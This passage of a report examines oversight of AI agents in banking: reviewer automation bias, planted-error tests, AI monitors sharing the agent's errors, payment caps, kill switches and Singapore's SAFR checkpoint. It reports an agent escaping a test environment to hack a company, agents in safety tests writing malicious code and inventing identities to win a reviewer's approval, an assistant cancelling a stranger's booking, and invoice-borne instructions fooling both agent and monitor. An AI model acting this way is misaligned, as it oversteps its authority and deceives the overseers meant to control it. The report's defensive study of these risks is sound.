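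Experienced reviewers catch more of a machine's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

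*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested fraud analysts on real payment transactions. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's fraud score made them faster but less accurate. Explanations of the score recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. A bank that shows its reviewers the score to save time may therefore miss more errors.

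That finding should be treated with caution because the study involved very few analysts. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues later modified the experiment to match real fraud work more closely, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They reached very different conclusions and found no evidence that the explanations helped. If small changes to an experiment can change the result that much, a bank can't assume that either study describes its own reviewers.

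*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. The experiments found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who trusts a machine only as much as a colleague can still miss most of its mistakes.

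The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

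A bank can apply that finding by asking what its reviewers know that the system doesn't. A reviewer who can call the customer, or who knows that a supplier has just changed banks, has an advantage over the fraud model, but one who only rereads the same data probably doesn't. Few of these experiments had people do the same job for months, though, and over that time their attention may fade or their skill may grow.

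Good systems are also harder to check because their errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A fraud reviewer who checks 240 decisions a day from a system that is wrong once in a thousand times will see about one error every four days. If rarity has the same effect in fraud review, the reviewer will miss a larger share of this system's errors than of a worse system's.

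### Two errors at Citigroup

A fair comparison between machines and people includes the mistakes people make. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He typed the amount into the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion.

A pop-up then showed him 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and he dismissed it. Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup lost about $48 million. In 2024 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks for the Bank of England, fined the business a total of almost £62 million.

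The regulators criticised the system as well as the trader. He could override the pop-up without reading all of it, and Citigroup had no block that would have rejected the whole basket. One message saying the order was over 7,000 times larger than intended would have been more useful than 711 warnings, but the software had no information about the size he intended. It could have required him to retype the total value, or rejected any basket above a fixed size.

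The second error happened in April 2024, when Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported it the following February. The payment had become stuck, so an employee entered it by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through, and the bank reversed the credit some hours later. No money left Citigroup.

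Banks often require two people to approve a payment. If each catches 90% of errors and they work independently, only 1% get past both. More get through when both people look at the same confusing screen, because they tend to miss the same errors and each may rely on the other to be careful. In a later study in the flight simulator, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many automation errors as people working alone. Citigroup's third employee caught the mistake by looking at different information. The size of the credit was hard to miss in the bank's balances, though it may have been easy to overlook among the zeros on the payment screen.

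Neither error shows how often Citigroup's employees make mistakes, because the bank handles enormous numbers of payments and trades and newspapers don't report the ones that go right. A bank that wants to compare an agent with its staff needs to measure how often the staff make mistakes on the same work, including mistakes that someone later corrects.

### Can a requirement for oversight do harm?

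In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because officials and suppliers can point to the human check as a safeguard.

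Green's own experiments support the first claim. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), he and Yiling Chen asked online volunteers to predict outcomes in lending and in releasing defendants before trial, with help from an algorithm's risk score. The volunteers couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. These volunteers have less training and less at stake than loan officers, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study weren't much better at spotting a biased system.

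A bank's risk committee might reject a system that wrongly freezes 5% of the accounts it flags, then accept it once a human reviewer is added. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of the wrongful freezes, the committee has approved a 4% error rate while believing the rate is much lower. The reviewer may also get the blame when a customer complains.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) accept much of the evidence but are less pessimistic. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, understands enough about the situation, has enough self-control and has the right intentions. A tired fraud reviewer may lack the self-control, and one who is paid by the case may lack the right intentions. The bank can do something about both problems.

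Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people may be involved in automated decisions for reasons other than catching errors. A person can explain a decision to the customer, or treat someone who has lost access to their money with dignity. These are good reasons to employ people, but a bank shouldn't count them as protection against mistakes, because an employee who can explain a wrongful account freeze but can't lift it hasn't corrected the error.

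Green proposes keeping human oversight but requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves its use. Banks don't normally seek public approval for their fraud systems, but they can require the same evidence. The committee in the example should have asked what share of wrongful freezes the reviewer would catch. If nobody knew, it should have judged the system as though the reviewer would catch none.

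### How to test a check

The most direct test is to plant errors and see who catches them. Airports test their security staff this way by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A bank can add invented payments to the review queue, each with a known mistake, such as a changed account number or a wrongly flagged customer. Reviewers know the bank does this but not which cases are planted. Separate software has to intercept the planted payments so that none goes out if a reviewer approves it.

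If the reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 84%. If they catch 180 of 240, the range narrows to about 69% to 80%. The bank should also report the rate separately for each kind of error, because reviewers might catch every wrong amount but hardly any fake suppliers.

A reviewer who rejects every decision catches every error, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false overrides, the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn. To measure that rate, the bank needs to also test reviewers on cases in which it knows the machine was right.

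The override rate, the share of all the machine's decisions that reviewers change, is simple to collect but easy to misread. A rate of 0.1% could mean that the reviewers aren't paying attention or that the machine is nearly always right. To interpret it, the bank needs to know the machine's error rate. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers change only 0.1% of all decisions, they catch at most one error in 20, and fewer if some of their changes are wrong.

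Short review times are another warning sign. If a file takes two minutes to read and reviewers approve most files in six seconds, they can't be reading them. But a longer time doesn't prove that they are paying attention, and a simple case may need only a few seconds. The bank can compare how long reviewers spent on the planted errors they caught and on those they missed, and check whether the catch rate falls towards the end of a shift.

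The bank can measure automation bias by hiding the machine's recommendation in a random half of the planted cases. If reviewers catch 85% of the errors when they judge for themselves and 60% when they see the recommendation first, seeing it lowers their detection rate by 25 percentage points. The bank could then ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation. That takes longer, so it may be practical only for the largest payments.

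Planting errors to test reviewers also makes errors more common. If one case in a thousand contains a real error and the bank plants one in every hundred, reviewers see about 11 times as many errors as they otherwise would. Judging by Wolfe and colleagues' results, this will probably make them more alert. A one-week test is therefore misleading, because reviewers may relax when it ends. If the bank plants errors all year, the extra alertness is a benefit. At 10,000 cases a day, planting one in every hundred adds about 100 cases, or a little over three hours of work.

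A bank should use the same results when deciding which payments to refer, since each review is less useful when reviewers catch few mistakes. The results may also show that the bank needs a better check rather than more reviewers. If three reviewers miss a fake supplier because the screen doesn't show when the account was added, a fourth will probably miss it too.

### Using one AI to check another

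Even good reviewers can't keep up with an agent that works continuously. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has spoken of plans to deploy agents that can run autonomously for hours. He said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. An agent that acts every five seconds for three hours takes 2,160 actions, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need 72 hours to check them all.

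The Financial Stability Board accepts in its draft that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or done by AI. One AI can read every step another takes, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. It might stop unusual payments and pass them to a person, who then has a short list of suspicious cases to review.

The danger is that the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors. A monitor that catches 90% of them misses ten. But if both systems run on the same language model and misread the same kind of invoice, the monitor may be unable to detect 40 of the errors. Even if it catches 90% of the other 60, it misses 46 in total.

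Buying the monitor from a different company helps less than it might seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially similar, even when the models came from different developers. Results on test questions may not carry over to payments, but a bank that chooses the best model for its agent and the second-best for its monitor may be choosing two models that make the same mistakes.

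If a fraudster's invoice contains hidden instructions that fool the agent, a monitor that reads the same invoice may follow them too. A bank can avoid some of this risk by giving the monitor different information. For example, the monitor could ignore the invoice and compare the account number on the payment with the one the bank verified when it first paid the supplier. An ordinary rule would be enough for a check that simple.

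A flawed monitor may still be better than relying on human reviewers alone, since one that misses 46 errors in 100 catches more than a team that misses 70. The bank can test the monitor and reviewers together by planting errors in the monitor's input and counting how many get past both. Suppose the monitor alone misses 10% and the reviewers alone miss 30%. If they fail independently, only 3% should get past both. If 8% do, the monitor and reviewers share a weakness, and the bank can examine those cases to find it.

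## Setting limits, stopping the system and carrying on without it

Some of a machine's errors will get past every check, and many delegated decisions take effect before anyone can check them. A bank can still limit in advance how much harm those errors can do.

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to pay invoices for its business customers. The agent would read each invoice, match it to an order and send the payment. It could send up to $10,000 at a time, up to 50 times a second, without human approval.

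### Giving the agent authority in stages

The bank can start with a trial in shadow mode, in which the agent has no live authority. The agent shouldn't have working payment credentials during the trial, because telling it not to pay is not enough. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as CNA notes. An agent that reads invoices is much less likely to break out of a test, but withholding the credentials takes the bank almost no effort.

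The next step is a canary deployment, in which the agent handles a small share of the live work. Hsu and colleagues include shadow mode and canary deployment in their catalogue of 55 controls for agents. The bank should choose the invoices at random, because an agent that pays the easiest 1% correctly may still make mistakes on the rest.

Some faults also appear only at full volume. Running the agent at 1% of its maximum speed, or one payment every two seconds, wouldn't show whether the bank's monitoring could keep up with 50 a second. Knight Capital's monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy. The bank therefore needs to increase the volume in steps and decide beforehand what result would make it stop.

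### Removing tools the agent doesn't need

The agent needs to read invoices and orders and submit payments from the accounts of customers who have signed up. It doesn't need to add payees, raise limits, close accounts or give another agent access. The bank could prohibit these actions in the agent's instructions, but it is safer not to provide the tools for them, because the agent can misread an instruction.

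An AI agent can break a rule that the software doesn't enforce. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and then couldn't undo it. The commentary warns of a similar gap in brokerage, where the customer's screen may show an order limit while the server accepts larger orders. A person using the screen would see the limit, but an agent that connects directly to the server might not.

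The bank also has to assess the combined permissions of its agents. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so together they can make a payment that none of them could make alone.

### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

At full speed, the invoice agent can send $500,000 a second. If it pays forged invoices at that rate for a minute before the bank stops it, it will have sent $30 million, even though every payment was within the $10,000 limit. The table compares three sets of limits in two cases, one where the bank stops the agent after a minute and one where the fault starts at 2:40 a.m. and nobody notices until 8 a.m.

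| Limits | Sent in one minute | Sent by 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment, 50 payments a second | $30 million | $9.6 billion |
| $10,000 per payment, 5 payments a second | $3 million | $960 million |
| $10,000 per payment, 50 payments a second, $500,000 in total | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The customers' accounts would probably be empty long before the agent sent $9.6 billion. But only the total cap keeps the maximum loss the same however long it takes to stop the agent. The agent would reach that cap in one second, and the payment system would reject the 51st payment.

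If the cap resets every minute, the agent can send $160 million by eight o'clock. If the bank runs 20 copies of the agent and each has its own cap, they can send $10 million between them. If the counter is half a second behind, another 25 payments worth $250,000 will get through. The bank therefore needs one cap for all the copies, a counter that includes each payment before it leaves, and a reset at most once a day.

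The cap must also leave room for normal business. If the agent usually pays $4 million a day, a $500,000 cap will stop it every morning, and staff will get used to raising the cap without asking why. The bank could instead allow $5 million a day in total but only $500,000 to accounts it has not paid before, including new account numbers for existing suppliers. Most forged invoices would count towards the smaller cap. A fault that paid every invoice twice could continue until the day's payments reached $5 million, but established suppliers are more likely than fraudsters to return the money.

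A system outside the agent has to enforce the cap. An agent that keeps its own running total may miscount, lose the total when it restarts, or accept a false claim in an invoice that the bank has raised the limit. If the payment system keeps the count and the agent's credentials don't allow it to change that count, these mistakes don't affect the cap. Knight's old order function relied on a counter in the same program and lost that protection when Knight moved the counter.

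### A second authorisation and an automatic halt

The bank can require a second authorisation for payments above $10,000. The payment system should enforce this by holding the money until it receives approval under a separate credential, which may belong to a person or another program. The agent must not be able to obtain that credential or create another agent that has it.

The agent may also try to talk someone into approving. SC Media's commentary reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety-evaluation runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The runs caused no harm outside the tests, and because they were deliberate stress tests, they don't show how often an invoice agent would do anything similar. But they are a good reason to show the second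 approver the bank's own records as well as the agent's explanation.

An automatic halt takes away the agent's authority before the agent reaches the cap, or when the problem isn't financial. A separate program might trigger the halt when payments to new accounts reach ten times their usual rate, or when the total paid stops matching the total invoiced. The program should revoke the agent's credentials instead of sending it a message to stop. In FT Longitude's survey, 42% of banks lacked defined kill switches, so many would have to build one first.

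A halt that depends on a monitoring program fails if that program crashes. The bank can guard against this by giving the agent a credential that expires unless the monitor renews it. If the credential lasts five minutes, the agent loses its authority within five minutes of the monitor failing. At full speed the agent could send $150 million in that time, so the expiry is useful only with a cap as well. The bank also has to test the halt on the live system, including whether it stops payments already in the queue.

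### A precedent in share trading

American brokers run checks like these under the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule applies to each broker's orders before they reach an exchange, whereas a market-wide trading halt stops everyone after prices have moved.

The broker's controls must reject any order that would take the total for a customer, or for the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that exceed set price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Only authorised people and accounts may have access to the trading system, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. With a narrow exception, the broker alone must directly manage these controls, even if the orders come from a customer's software. It must review them at least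 once a year.

The limit on total exposure serves the same purpose as the $500,000 cap, and exclusive control means the customer sending the orders can't switch it off. The rule is strong evidence that a firm can check every action at machine speed without a person reviewing it.

The rule is weaker evidence that the checks will work. It already applied to Knight in August 2012, but Knight hadn't connected its $2 million account limit to the router. At Citigroup in London, automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the mistaken $444 billion order and let the other $189 billion through. The rule also lets brokers choose their own thresholds, which they can set too high to be much use.

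Payments need tighter limits than trades. A broker that buys shares by mistake can usually sell them again at some loss, but a bank that sends an instant payment to a thief may lose all of it. A program can easily check the price and size of an order. Limits are harder to set for an agent that writes to customers or resets their passwords, though the bank can at least cap how many times it does so.

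### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), with financial firms and technology companies, published a framework for such checks called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* describes it as a set of checkpoints between an agent's decision and its execution.

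Before paying a supplier $9,000, the invoice agent would submit a structured record of the proposed payment, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. The system would check that the agent was on the bank's register, then retrieve the relevant rules from a controls repository, which holds the bank's policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and customers' instructions. A component called the disposition engine would compare the payment with those rules and choose one of four outcomes: deny it, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or allow it but flag it for monitoring. Finally, the system would add the decision to a log designed to reveal any later tampering.

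According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can install SAFR in two ways. With native integration, the agent itself produces the record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway looks safer because a faulty agent might act without producing a record, and the cap should sit outside the agent for the same reason. A bank that prefers native integration can get much of the same protection if its payment system refuses any request without an approved record.

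Neither method can guarantee that the agent's stated reasons are true. If the agent accepts a forged invoice as genuine, the record will contain a convincing reason for paying it. The checkpoint therefore needs rules that use independent information, as does an AI monitor.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate either. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) cites MAS as reporting that industry members have applied it to payments and treasury work, with agents executing routine transactions within set mandates. According to Fintech News Singapore, the white paper includes examples from OCBC, Bank of Singapore, Mastercard and Visa.

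These examples show that banks can build the checkpoint. The accounts of the trials don't include how many harmful actions it stopped or how many legitimate ones it blocked, so readers can't judge how well it works. Bryan Keasberry of the compliance software company Fenergo says in The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* that many banks are still running AI pilots in controlled environments.

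### Agent Reliability Profiles

SAFR applies to one action at a time. Hsu and colleagues want a bank to make an Agent Reliability Profile for each agent. The profile is a signed record of the whole installation, including the model version, the tools, the credentials and the name of the person accountable for the agent.

The bank would place the invoice agent at T4 on a five-step scale of autonomy. At T0, an agent can only read or suggest; at T4, it acts without approval while software blocks anything outside its limits. The bank would also list the agent's permitted and prohibited actions from twelve classes, graded mainly by how hard they are to undo. A draft is fully reversible, a hold is partly reversible and a payment is irreversible. The last class covers creating other agents or giving them credentials, which can multiply the effect of any mistake.

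A bank needs more than a written policy to set an agent's level of autonomy. At T2, a person approves every material action. If the approval logs show that staff accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, which means it does the whole task itself and asks for help only when it is unsure.

The proposal has three levels of evidence. At the first, the bank compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running tests. This can reveal problems such as an agent that should only read data but has a credential that lets it make changes. At the second level the bank tests the agent, and at the third an independent assessor tests it. A second-level test might well have shown Knight that its account limit didn't stop the router.

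A Profile doesn't block payments, so a bank would also need a checkpoint like SAFR's. Hsu and colleagues describe the two as halves of one mechanism, in which the Profile lets outsiders inspect the limits and runtime controls enforce them. The proposal is a working draft and has yet to be tried on real deployments. Hsu and colleagues write that one sign of success would be findings that surprise the banks, such as controls they had documented but never configured.

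### Stopping without causing more harm

If the bank halts the invoice agent on the last day of the month, its customers' suppliers may not get paid. The bank therefore has to define a safe state, the condition in which a halted system does the least harm. The invoice agent could stop sending payments but keep them in the queue, and the bank could warn customers about the delay.

The safe state is less obvious for a fraud system. If the bank switches the system off, releasing every payment lets fraud through, while holding every payment stops customers from paying for anything. It is often better to fall back on a simple rule, such as holding large transfers to new payees. Card networks already offer a similar service called stand-in processing, in which the network approves or refuses card payments under limits agreed in advance with the bank if the bank's system doesn't respond.

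A graduated stop can reduce the harm further. The bank might first block the agent's payments to new accounts, then all payments not due that day, then the rest. This suits a fault that develops slowly. When losses could grow by $500,000 a second, the bank should stop all payments first and restore the safest ones a few minutes later.

BRED's partial shutdown in December is a real example of a graduated stop at a bank, but people seem to have chosen which services to keep running, and they were responding to an intruder rather than a faulty agent. Hsu and colleagues want any T4 agent to have a tested safe state that covers everything from halting dangerous actions to full recovery, but there are no results yet on how well this works in practice.

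### Keeping staff able to take over

People lose skills they don't use, and they have to take over from automated systems when conditions are already abnormal. Hsu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) and later experiments as evidence that monitoring a competent machine makes a person less able to take over from it. The employee who entered Citigroup's $81 trillion credit was using a back-up screen that staff rarely needed.

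A bank may also have too few people to take over the agent's work. If the agent pays 20,000 invoices a day and an employee needs two minutes for each, replacing it would take about 83 people working eight-hour shifts. A bank with only ten could pay 2,400 a day, and its backlog would grow by 17,600 a day. It would therefore have to run a much smaller service while working manually. The bank should decide in advance which payments to make first, such as wages and taxes, and how many days the others can wait.

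Regular practice on real work is probably the best remedy for lost skill. If staff handled a random 5% of the invoices, the bank would need about four people to do it, and it would also learn how often staff make mistakes. It could occasionally run for a day without the agent, when staff would pay only the urgent invoices and leave the rest until the next day.

Hsu and colleagues suggest recording how long someone takes to acknowledge the agent's request for help, how long it is before they are competently in control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Banks rehearse for outages, but restoring a server doesn't show whether an employee can still judge a difficult invoice. Hsu and colleagues consider it an open research question whether tests of complacent reviewers predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. They also argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe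 state may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an unreliable person.

### Unwinding half-finished actions

When the invoice agent reaches its $500,000 cap after one second, all 50 payments may still be waiting for confirmation. Staff may pay the $500,000 twice if they assume the payments failed and resend them, or leave some suppliers unpaid if they assume the payments went through.

The usual solution is to give each payment a unique reference before sending it, so that the payment system can reject a second payment with the same reference. Staff can then resend any payment they aren't sure went through. Within its own ledger, a bank can also use a database transaction, which either debits one account and credits the other or does neither. Banks have relied on these methods for decades.

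Database transactions don't cover everything an agent might do. Suppose an agent that handles account takeovers freezes an account, resets the password, orders a new card and texts the customer. If the bank halts it after the second step, the customer is locked out with no explanation, and a database transaction can't include the text message. When an agent chooses its own sequence of steps, the bank can't write a single plan for undoing every possible sequence, but it can record how to reverse each kind of action and require a second authorisation for those it can't reverse. After a halt, staff or another program can finish the sequence or undo the completed steps, latest first.

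SAFR's log would help staff reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do, but they would still have to check which actions it completed. Hsu and colleagues include rollback among their controls and propose measuring how often an agent recovers successfully and how long that takes. Until banks publish such measurements, they have much better evidence that they can reverse a ledger entry than that they can reverse an agent's work across several systems.

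### Changing limits quickly enough

A risk committee may take weeks to change a cap, while a new scam can spread in an afternoon. Wei You Pan of MongoDB says in The Business Times that he asked a leader of a global bank about adjusting an agent's mandate in real time. The leader called it a difficult question that needed more analysis.

A bank could sensibly let software tighten limits automatically but allow only people to loosen them. For example, it could approve two daily caps on payments to new accounts in advance and have the system lower the cap from $500,000 to $100,000 when fraud reports rise sharply. Two managers would have to agree to restore the higher cap. A mistaken cut would delay some honest payments, and someone could file false reports to trigger one, so the bank should weigh false alarms as it would for any other protective action.

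Some limits can also adjust automatically to market volatility. In the study of trading agents, a fixed setting determined how much the agents borrowed, even though market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. If a bank limits the likely daily loss instead, an agent allowed a $5.7 million position in the calmest market could hold only $1 million in the most volatile. Banks' trading desks have used these value-at-risk limits since the 1990s. But the limits depend on past prices, and many banks' models badly underestimated losses in the 2008 crisis.

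The agent itself can change just as suddenly. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a supplier releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the agent's Profile until it has retested the agent, and the AI oversight committee sees the suspension the same day. If the bank also halts the invoice agent during the retest, its ten employees will have to make the urgent payments, unless the supplier lets the bank keep using the old version.

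## Who is responsible when no person made the decision

Caps and halts limit the harm from wrong decisions, but some of those decisions will still hurt customers, and a customer who loses money will want to know who is responsible. If a clerk made the decision, the bank can at least name the clerk, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible when a machine makes it.

### A payroll frozen at 2:40 a.m.

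Suppose a removals company has always paid its 60 employees through an agency, and this month it starts paying them directly. On the evening before payday, the bookkeeper uses a new laptop to add 60 payees and schedule £150,000 in wages for the morning. This looks like a thief preparing to empty the account, so the bank's AI agent freezes the account at 2:40 a.m.

Four parties had a part in the freeze:

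- The model supplier had released a new version of the agent's language model three weeks earlier. It caught more thefts in tests, and the release notes warned that it was more suspicious of large groups of new payees.
- The bank's data team had labelled all 60 employees as new payees. It used the natural definition, under which a payee is new if the account has never paid them before.
- The executive who approved the agent had seen a three-month trial in which 4% of its freezes were wrong, a lower share than the bank's staff managed. Her staff retested the agent after the update, and she required a person to review every freeze.
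- The night reviewer looked at the freeze at 2:52, found the agent's explanation plausible and phoned the company, but nobody answered. He followed the bank's procedure, which was to leave the freeze in place and pass the case to the business accounts team at nine.

That team reached the case at four in the afternoon, after the day's last payroll run, so the wages arrived on Monday. Some employees missed their rent. The bank apologised and paid the company £40,000. All four parties can truthfully say they did their part reasonably.

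### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the classic argument that cases like this can leave nobody to blame. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen the result.
2. For some of the things machines do, no person had that control and foresight.
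3. It is therefore unfair to blame anybody for the harm that results.

Matthias explains that the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual. The operator knows from it what the machine will do, and so is responsible for the results of using it. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible for the fault. This arrangement fails when a machine learns, because nobody can write down in advance everything it will do.

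One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift also learns by trial and error, so it is bound to make some mistakes.

Matthias doesn't think supervision solves the problem. People can't supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has information they lack, and banks often delegate decisions for those reasons. But he also thinks society can't do without such machines, so it will have to change its moral practice and laws.

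Unlike the lift, the payday agent probably doesn't retrain itself while it works, so the bank can test each version before using it. But no one at the bank or the supplier can tell by inspecting the model what it will do about 60 new payees, and the agent chooses its own steps.

Many failures that look like responsibility gaps are the result of ordinary carelessness. Neither Knight Capital's router nor Bank of America's fraud filter learned from data, and each firm's mistakes are easy to identify. A bank that claims nobody could have known about a fault should first have to show that it checked for faults.

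### Did anybody control the freeze?

A common reply to the premise about control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. A commander who deploys such a weapon doesn't choose each target, but does decide whether, where and for how long to deploy it. On this view, those decisions give the commander enough control to be responsible.

The executive was in a similar position. The agent could freeze accounts only because she had approved it. She could have let it hold individual payments but not freeze whole accounts, or required a person's approval before it froze an account with wages due.

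This reply is persuasive, but control has to mean more than that the harm would not have happened without her. The freeze also would not have happened if the company had used another bank, but nobody would say that the bookkeeper controlled it. The executive is different because she could shape the agent's authority in detail, had staff to advise her and could withdraw that authority at any time. The reviewer could lift one freeze but couldn't change how the agent handled later cases.

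Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. The payday case doesn't require that conclusion. The executive controlled what the agent was allowed to do, but it remains open whether that makes her responsible for everything it did.

### Could anybody have foreseen it?

The executive could have estimated how often the agent would wrongly freeze a company's account on a payday, even though nobody predicted that it would happen to this company. If the agent freezes ten business accounts a night and 4% of the freezes are wrong, it makes about 146 wrongful freezes a year. A company that pays wages monthly has 12 paydays a year, so about five of those freezes should fall on a payday. The real number is probably higher, because paydays bring unusually large payments.

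Blycha and colleagues argue that the law of negligence requires a defendant to have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it would come about. One case they cite is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy was burned when one exploded. The explosion was a surprise, but anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. By the same reasoning, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk a bank knowingly takes, so the bank can't use it as an excuse.

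Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own legal registry for agents. Negligence law also mainly settles who has to pay, and legal liability may require less than moral blame. But the moral argument is similar. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, say it is fair to blame a car company's manager for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour.

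Matthias rejects this kind of answer in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, he writes, that statistic is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right that the executive can't tell from an estimate of five frozen payrolls a year which five companies to protect. But she could protect all of them by having the agent check for scheduled wages before it freezes any account. If she could foresee the harm well enough to prevent it, it seems she could foresee it well enough to be responsible for it.

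### A policy and a particular act

The executive therefore has to answer for an error rate of 4%, but she may not be to blame for this Friday's freeze, which is what the company's owner is angry about. Suppose the agent prevents £3 million of theft a year but delays five payrolls. She could defend that policy to every business customer in advance. Similarly, a minister who sets a speed limit of 60 instead of 30 knows that more people will die and has to defend the limit, but hasn't killed the people who die on that road.

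Matthias similarly says that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning about the risks, but that this is separate from responsibility for what one lift did.

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because each party in the payday case knew something the others didn't. The supplier knew that the new version was more likely to treat groups of payees as suspicious. The data team knew that its "new" payees could include people who had been employees for twenty years. The executive knew the error rate, and the reviewer knew that it was the last Friday of the month. Anyone who knew all of this could probably have prevented the freeze, or at least released the wages by breakfast. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm that none of them chose.

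If none of the four did anything wrong, there is no blame to divide among them. But somebody should have had the job of putting the facts together, and if the bank never gave anyone that job, whoever organised the work that way bears some blame. That won't explain every case, since even a well-organised bank will occasionally freeze the wrong account. So there can be acts for which nobody is to blame, but they should be much rarer than banks might like to claim.

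Some philosophers accept that there is a responsibility gap but deny that it matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller would accept blameless AI failures if the failure rate is as low as technology allows.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet settled which precautions are reasonable for AI and that this approach may leave the question to technical experts. The bank's engineers might consider a 4% error rate excellent, while the 60 unpaid employees might ask why a machine could stop their wages at all.

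*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome such gaps. Peter Königs takes the milder view that gaps exist but need not be a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That reply depends heavily on the word "gap". The owner of the removals company might be content to have nobody to blame, as long as the bank explained the freeze, made up for it and prevented another.

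### What remains after the bank has paid

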